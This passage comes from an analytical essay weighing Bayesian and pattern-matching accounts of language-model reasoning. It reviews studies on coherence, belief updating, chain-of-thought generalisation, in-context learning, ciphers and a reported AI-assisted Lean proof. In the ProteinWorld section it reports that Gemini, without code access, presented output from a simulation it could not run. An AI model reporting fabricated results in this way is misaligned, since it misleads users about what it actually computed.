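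Filbry and colleagues tested three models on 30 such scenarios. Ten concerned an event and its negation, ten used two wordings of the same event, and ten used a series of thresholds, where a fall below $140, for example, can't be more likely than a fall below $150. When each question had its own chat, most combinations of model and test produced violations more than half the time. When the questions shared a chat, Gemini's rate fell to 10%, and Gemma 4 31B failed only once in 30 scenarios.

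The separate-chat figures probably overstate the incoherence. Filbry and colleagues sampled each answer with some randomness and counted any discrepancy, however small, so a model might fail the test by giving slightly different answers to the same question. The shared-chat figures probably understate it, because a model that can see its earlier answer of 35% needs only to subtract it from 100%, which tests arithmetic more than a stable underlying belief.

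### Proteins and twenty questions

The next tests required models to update their beliefs over a series of observations. In ProteinWorld, the prompt describes eight invented types of protein and the statistical distribution of measurements for each. The model chooses one of six experiments, receives the result, and gives a probability for each type. Because the prompt specifies the whole problem, an outside program can calculate the correct posterior. Each of the 40 runs allowed six rounds.

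One worked case has four proteins with equal priors. A measurement comes out at −1.47. For a protein whose measurements have mean μ and variance σ², the likelihood of a result y is

exp(−(y − μ)² / 2σ²) / √(2πσ²)

Xylocorein has a mean of −0.78 and a variance of 0.43, which gives a likelihood of 0.354. Nebulase has a mean of 0.94 and a variance of 0.81, which gives a likelihood of 0.012. The likelihoods for the other two proteins are negligible. The posterior for Xylocorein is therefore 0.354/(0.354 + 0.012), or 96.7%. Gemma 4 31B picked the right protein without reasoning but gave it a probability of only 64.3%, compared with 96.7% when it used reasoning.

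Without reasoning, all five models tested drifted far from the correct posterior after a few experiments. An ideal Bayesian that chose its own experiments ended with at least 30 percentage points more probability on the true answer than they did. With reasoning, the three models that supported it came very close to the exact posterior, and Gemma 4 31B identified proteins as well as the ideal Bayesian did. The remaining errors were mostly arithmetic slips or cases where a model ran out of tokens before finishing. The models also used thousands of tokens to recheck correct answers.

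Nobody could specify the correct probabilities in advance for a game of twenty questions about animals, so Filbry and colleagues compared each model's beliefs with those implied by its own answers to single questions, such as whether a given animal swims. Reasoning again reduced the errors considerably, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

In a harder version of ProteinWorld, the measurements depend on each other in complicated ways, so the posterior has no exact formula. The standard solution is to have a computer draw many random cases and average the results. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers to one such problem.

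| Protein | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 10.2% | 54.6% | 37.2% | 36.0% |
| Glycorectin | 0.8% | 45.4% | 21.4% | 21.6% |
| Luminase | 4.3% | 0% | 14.8% | 16.2% |
| Somatoplexin | 84.7% | 0% | 26.6% | 26.1% |

With reasoning alone, Gemini set up the problem correctly, including the need for a simulation, but then reported output from a simulation it could not run. When told not to simulate, it reasoned from the average values and wrongly ruled out two proteins. With access to Python, it wrote a correct simulation whose answers were within about 1.5 percentage points of the reference.

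### Written and unwritten inference

Without reasoning, a model produces each token in one forward pass, a single run through the network's layers. With reasoning, it writes down intermediate results that it can use in later passes. In the Xylocorein case, Gemma listed the priors, worked out the four likelihoods one by one, then applied Bayes' rule.

This success is weak evidence that the model's forecasts come from a posterior. Bayes' rule and the formula for a normal distribution appear in many textbooks, so a model can apply them even if its unaided forecasts are poor. Gemma's 64.3% and 96.7% are an example of this gap within one model. When Gemini uses Python, it chooses and writes the program, but the program does the averaging.

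The models' failures without written reasoning are also weak evidence against the idea that they do Bayesian inference internally. In ProteinWorld, the model has to compute a numerical posterior from a list of means and variances, which takes a lot of arithmetic in very few forward passes. The posterior account mainly concerns how a model continues a series of examples. The coin and function experiments test this more directly, and there the models came closer to the Bayesian answer, although with clear departures.

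A defender of the posterior account could argue that a reasoning model satisfies the functional claim for simple ProteinWorld problems, because the claim concerns outputs, regardless of how many steps produce them. This is fair, but it changes what the claim is about. The cross-entropy theorem concerns a pretrained network's next-token forecasts and gives no reason to expect a chatbot to write out a correct calculation. The model's agreement with Bayes' rule also depends on a prompt that spells out the hypotheses and likelihoods. Most prompts don't, so the model would have to choose them before it could apply the rule.

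Developers can also train a model to give Bayesian answers. Filbry and colleagues cite work by Qiu and co-authors (2026) on "Bayesian teaching", which fine-tunes language models to update their beliefs as a Bayesian would over a sequence of observations. If a model trained this way succeeds without writing out the steps, it must compute something equivalent to the update internally. That would be closer to the inference in Müller and colleagues' prior-data fitted networks and, like those networks, would not show what ordinary pretraining produces.

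A version of ProteinWorld could more directly test the inference a model does without writing out its reasoning. The prompt would list labelled sample measurements instead of each protein's mean and variance, then give a new measurement with a blank for its label. Researchers could turn reasoning off and compare the model's next-token probabilities to the posterior predictive under a prior they had estimated from other prompts.

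## What failures and successes on unfamiliar problems show

Writing out their reasoning brought Gemini and Gemma close to exact Bayesian answers, but the problems were of a kind that textbooks cover. Sceptics suspect that a model's written steps, known as a chain of thought, imitate steps in its training text and fail when a problem calls for different ones. The best evidence for this form of the pattern-matching hypothesis comes from networks for which researchers controlled all the training data.

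### Chains of thought outside the training data

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained networks from scratch on two ways of transforming a string of letters. Rotation moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPL becomes NCCY. Shifting moves the first letter to the end, so APPL becomes PPLA. Each problem consists of a string and symbols for two operations. The network writes the result of the first operation, then the final answer.

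The networks made no errors on the combinations they had trained on. The table shows how they performed on new combinations of two familiar operations.

| Training combinations | Test combination | Written step correct | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate–rotate, rotate–shift, shift–rotate | Shift–shift | 100% | 0.01% |
| Rotate–shift, shift–rotate, shift–shift | Rotate–rotate | 100% | 0.01% |
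| Rotate–shift | Shift–rotate | 0% | 100% |
| Shift–rotate | Rotate–shift | 0% | 100% |

In the first row, every training problem that began with a shift continued with a rotation. The network apparently learned to rotate after a shift, whatever the second symbol was. Zhao and colleagues trace the few right answers to strings such as ANAN, for which rotating and shifting give the same result. Only 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings (0.006%) have this property, which fits the reported 0.01%. In the last two rows, the networks performed the operations in the order they had trained on. Their answers were right only because the order of these two operations doesn't matter. When Zhao and colleagues replaced rotation with reversing the string, which made the order matter, the answers were wrong.

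Changes of length were just as damaging. Networks trained on four-letter strings got nothing right with three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to get back to four. Two pretrained models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B, did little better after fine-tuning on the same kind of problem, scoring 8.5% and 0.01% on new combinations. Corrupting 5% of the prompt cut their accuracy from 100% to 32% and 10%, although the right answer is unclear when a letter of the string itself is missing.

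These results support the pattern-matching hypothesis for networks with very narrow training. Other parts of the study are weaker evidence. Zhao and colleagues also report scores of zero for operations that were partly or wholly new, but the symbol for the new operation never appeared in training and the prompt didn't explain it, so no reasoner could have known what it meant. The networks also saw at most three combinations, and in Panwar and colleagues' regression experiments, networks trained on two to eight tasks never generalised either. Zhao and colleagues didn't test whether training on dozens or thousands of operations would have led the networks to follow the second symbol. The networks needed very little new data to correct the habit, and quickly learned a new transformation when it made up about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data.

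Zhao and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the expected loss on test problems:

test loss ≤ training loss + 2BΔ + B√(ln(1/δ)/2n)

B is the largest possible loss, n is the number of training examples, and δ is the accepted chance that the limit fails. Δ is the total variation distance between the training and test distributions. If none of the test problems occurs in training, Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2B, twice the largest possible loss. The theorem therefore allows failure on new problems but doesn't predict it.

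### Learning formal tasks from up to 100 examples

Zhao and colleagues' prompts contained no worked examples, so their study didn't test in-context learning. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) tested it with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE. Eight of the nine tasks had yes-or-no answers, such as whether a string of binary digits contains an even number of zeros (parity) or whether a path through a maze reaches the exit. The ninth asked for a vending-machine balance. The prompts contained up to 100 examples, and each model made 1.89 million predictions. Because de Wynter deliberately mislabelled 5% of the data, a model that had learned a task perfectly would score about 95%.

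Accuracy rose with the number of examples and usually peaked at 50 to 100 examples. For each task, the table shows the models' average accuracy with the best kind of prompt, next to the accuracy of the best of three conventional machine-learning methods.

| Task | Language models | Conventional method |
|---|---|---|
| Find a fixed pattern in a string | 94% | 87% |
| Check a vending-machine balance | 81% | 84% |
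| Parity | 80% | 95% |
| Check the result of stack operations | 73% | 72% |
| Recognise a reversed string | 61% | 72% |
| Check a path through a maze | 63% | – |
| Calculate a vending-machine balance | 16% | – |

The comparison favours the conventional methods because they trained on 2,000 examples per task. De Wynter also counted answers in the wrong format as errors, which explains why some prompts scored far below the 50% expected from guessing.

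In one variation, de Wynter replaced the instructions with random words. With enough examples, the models did about as well as before. Shuffling the examples also made little difference. Both results suggest that the models were learning from the examples. They also count against any version of the pattern-matching hypothesis in which a model needs a familiar description of the task.

The opposing evidence comes from five test sets per task, one drawn from the same distribution as the examples and four increasingly different from it. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.6 from each set to the next, and by 1.4 when the prompt asked for a chain of thought. These are probably percentage points, since that fits the reported spread of the scores. If so, the total decline was only about 2 points on average and 6 with a chain of thought, though it reached 11 for GPT-4o. De Wynter's word "brittle" fits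 the GPT-4o decline better than the 2-point average.

De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a form of learning, but not a robust one. In the usual mathematical theory of learning, a learner only has to succeed on the distribution its examples came from, while de Wynter requires success on any distribution. Even an ideal Bayesian can fail that test. Suppose the example strings with an even number of zeros happen to be the short ones. The rules "an even number of zeros" and "short" then fit the examples equally well, so the Bayesian's choice between them depends on its prior, and it may be wrong once the test includes long strings.

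The differences between tasks are harder to explain with the posterior account. A hundred examples of string reversal should leave a Bayesian with little doubt about the rule, yet the models averaged 61%. They either failed to infer the rule or could not apply it reliably. De Wynter excluded reasoning models, but expects them to do better while keeping some of the same weaknesses.

### Ciphers and probable answers

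Older research found that models do worse when the right answer is an unlikely piece of text. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, most of which a simple procedure can solve whatever the words are. One task was to decode a shift cipher, in which every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The prompt gave the shift and an example.

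GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages with a shift of 13 when the answer was an ordinary sentence, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" It decoded only 13% when the answer was a jumble like "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" The size of the shift mattered even more. GPT-4 scored 82% with a shift of 1, 76% with 3 and at least 50% with 13, the three most common shifts in internet text. It scored below 3% with every other shift, including 2. Its wrong answers were often fluent. For one message with a shift of 12, the correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", but GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

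Sorting results make it less likely that the rare tasks were simply harder. GPT-4 correctly sorted 80% of word lists into alphabetical order but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order, which comes up about 150 times less often in internet text. For numbers, where ascending and descending order come up about equally often, it correctly sorted 82% of lists into ascending order and 80% into descending order.

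McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on a preview of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Most of the gap between common and rare tasks had disappeared. For example, o1 scored 100% at forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% from the second letters, where GPT-4 had scored 76% and 3%. The gap returned when the problems were harder. The probability of the answer still affected o1's accuracy, which on ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. The model also used more tokens on improbable answers.

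*Strategy-Induct* (2026) suggests that models struggle with rare shifts partly because they lack a procedure. It describes a method that has models work out a step-by-step strategy for a task before attempting it. The method helped most on less common shifts, possibly because the strategy explained what to do when a letter moves past the end of the alphabet.

Current models solve much harder ciphers. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) reports that Carter Church took six hours with GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter from Napoleon's army that had gone unsolved for more than 200 years. According to an account quoted in Schneier's *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message* (2026), the same model chose an unbroken message from the German Enigma machine, guessed that it contained the place name "Rosenow" twice, and wrote its own software to search for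 the key. Writing that software resembles a remedy McCoy and colleagues suggested in 2024, combining a language model with components that make no probabilistic judgements, such as Python programs. Neither success shows whether answer probability still affects a current model that works without tools. Researchers would have to repeat the original tests with the same sentences to find out.

### Why Bayes' rule predicts the same errors

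McCoy and colleagues derived their prediction about answer probability from Bayes' rule. For a coded message and a possible answer,

P(answer | message) ∝ P(message | answer) P(answer)

In a shift cipher, only one answer can produce a given message, so a decoder needs the prior, P(answer), only if it is unsure of some letters. Suppose a message correctly decodes to "We sat by the five", but "We sat by the fire" is 1,000 times as probable a sentence. If the decoder's reading of the disputed letter favours "five" by 200 to 1, the posterior odds favour "fire" by 5 to 1, and a Bayesian would give the wrong answer. If the reading favoured "five" by 10,000 to 1, the Bayesian would get it right.

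A pattern matcher that drifts towards familiar word sequences would make the same mistake, so such errors alone cannot distinguish the two accounts. The improvement in o1 doesn't distinguish them either. Careful written steps make the evidence about each letter more reliable, which reduces the influence of a Bayesian's prior, but a pattern matcher could also benefit from splitting an unfamiliar problem into familiar steps. McCoy and colleagues say they don't claim that models calculate a prior and a likelihood.

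Bayes' rule explains the effect of the shift less well. Since the prompt specified a shift of 2 and gave an example, a Bayesian would have had little doubt about the task. GPT-4's failure looks more like difficulty with the calculation, as in the small networks that couldn't detect rotations after relabelling. The failure also fits the pattern-matching hypothesis, because text with a shift of 2 is rare.

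A stricter test would measure the prior first. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave three small models random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced each one. A random string is no evidence for any shift, so the answers should reflect only the models' prior preferences. All three favoured some shifts over others, and Gemma 3 4B strongly favoured one. Cheng and colleagues think this preference may reflect the shift of 3 in Julius Caesar's cipher.

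This doesn't show that the models are Bayesian, and Cheng and colleagues don't assume that they are. With no evidence in the prompts, their method amounts to averaging the models' log odds and moving the result slightly towards equal probabilities, so it would find a "prior" in any system that outputs probabilities. But researchers could use such a prior to predict how often a model will mistake one shift for another when a real message provides weak evidence. A pattern matcher might make errors in the same direction, but there would be no reason to expect them at the rates Bayes' rule gives.

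### Extrapolation directed by context

Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025), in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, propose a position between the parrot account and the view that large models have developed advanced, human-like reasoning. They argue that models extrapolate from "priors" in their training data, and that the prompt determines which priors a model uses. In a model that has only been pretrained, worked examples select the priors. After instruction tuning, a plain request can also select them. When the prompt does not bring up relevant training data, or there is none, the model produces fluent but wrong answers.

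Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues' main example is the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =". A capable model answers 12, because the first two sums are each one too high. They think this refutes the parrot account, since the most likely token after "8 + 3 =" is 11. That is true without the earlier sums, but given the whole prompt, 12 may well be the most likely continuation. The example therefore refutes only a version of the parrot account in which the model ignores most of the prompt.

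The middle position, context-directed extrapolation, predicts partial success on unusual versions of familiar tasks, with performance declining as relevant training data become scarcer. The strict pattern-matching hypothesis predicts failure. An exact Bayesian whose tasks treat all symbols alike would do as well on a rare version as on a common one, once the prompt had made the rule clear. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues cite experiments with arithmetic in base 9 instead of base 10, where models did worse than usual but better than chance. They also cite *Illusion or Algorithm?*, a study of the Pythia family of models, as evidence that models complete repeated sequences of random tokens less well when those tokens are rare in the pretraining data. An induction head that worked equally well for every token would not show this decline.

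Another of their examples fits the strict hypothesis better. GPT-4 solved up to 36% of planning problems about stacking blocks. When researchers consistently replaced terms such as "blue block" with unrelated words but kept the problems' structure the same, its score fell to 0% without an example and 2% with one.

Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues also argue that models can extend a generalisation from the prompt or the training data, but cannot use what they know to work out the right generalisation for a new kind of problem. They think more training data will not remove this limit. They think the same of training on reasoning, because models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 still failed on unusual versions of tasks. Neither the posterior account nor the parrot account implies such a limit.

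The position is less precise than the posterior account. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues cite Xie and colleagues' Bayesian theory as support because it also relies on pretraining. But they give no formula for how far a prompt should move a forecast and no measure of how far a model can extrapolate, so a defender of the position could describe any success as extrapolation and any failure as a lack of relevant data.

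### New mathematics

Unsolved mathematical problems are a useful test because the training data cannot contain the answer. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, on 20 November 2026. Alpöge works at Anthropic and found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge, who described guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

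This rules out the versions of the pattern-matching hypothesis in which a model needs a close match for the whole solution. Mathematicians had looked for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years without finding one, so Claude had no proof to retrieve or to copy with small changes. The result is also hard to reconcile with the ceiling that Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues predict. They could reply that Alpöge supplied the crucial generalisation and Claude extended it, but the record of the work would have to support this, and Alpöge's remark about the final stage suggests that Claude did more than carry out a plan.

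A weaker pattern-matching account could still explain each small step of a new proof by its resemblance to steps in earlier proofs, but resemblance alone can't explain the new arrangement of those steps. If every step had ten familiar-looking continuations, a 100-step proof would be one of 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences. Nearly all the others would prove nothing of interest, so something has to select the steps that lead towards the goal.

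Part of the selection can come from outside the model. In *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*, a post about another reported success, Schneier (2026) argues that AI is good at mathematics that involves a lot of searching and testing. A system that proposes many steps and has a program reject the bad ones can succeed even if most of its proposals fail. But rejecting errors doesn't make a search through 10¹⁰⁰ sequences feasible, so the proposals must still be far better than a random choice among familiar steps.

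In Schneier's post, Claude Fable 5.1 produced a solution to a 370-year-old cipher in 44 minutes, but a reader's comment links to a document that disputes the solution. A short cipher may have several fluent readings, and a model with a strong prior for fluent text could settle on the wrong one. Proofs checked in Lean avoid this problem because Lean accepts a proof only if its steps are valid.

The success is also compatible with the failures described earlier. Zhao and colleagues studied narrowly trained networks, and most of the models that McCoy and colleagues and de Wynter tested date from 2023 and 2024. A model could prove a famous conjecture and still decode improbable sentences less accurately than probable ones. It therefore remains plausible that accuracy depends partly on how common a task is in the training text, but not that models succeed only on common tasks.

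Bender's description of new output as a remix is also consistent with the proof, which uses existing symbols and rules of inference, as human proofs do. Lean works only on form. It checks whether each line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, which requires no understanding of prime numbers. Proving a theorem in Lean is thus a clear case of a task that a system can solve by manipulating form, and the 2021 paper predicted that language models would succeed at such tasks. But if the description is defended this way, such tasks now include some of the hardest problems in mathematics, so "only a remix" may still be a claim about meaning but is no longer a reason to expect poor results.

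Proponents of the posterior account can't claim the proof as evidence either. A proof's correctness doesn't depend on how its author found it, so it doesn't show whether Claude's forecasts match a posterior predictive. Nobody has specified a prior over proofs to compare with Claude's choices. Standard Bayesian theory also leaves out the difficulty of mathematics. An ideal Bayesian gives every theorem a probability of 1 from the start, because the axioms imply it, and so learns nothing from a proof, whereas real mathematicians and models are uncertain because they haven't done the calculation.

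Researchers could still test whether a model handles this kind of uncertainty in a Bayesian way by asking for its probability that each of several hundred unproved statements is true, then asking again after giving it partial results, such as a special case or a failed search for counterexamples. Suppose its probabilities changed as its own stated likelihoods implied, and about 70% of the statements it had rated at 70% later turned out to be true. These results would support the functional claim for mathematical judgements, which a finished proof cannot do.
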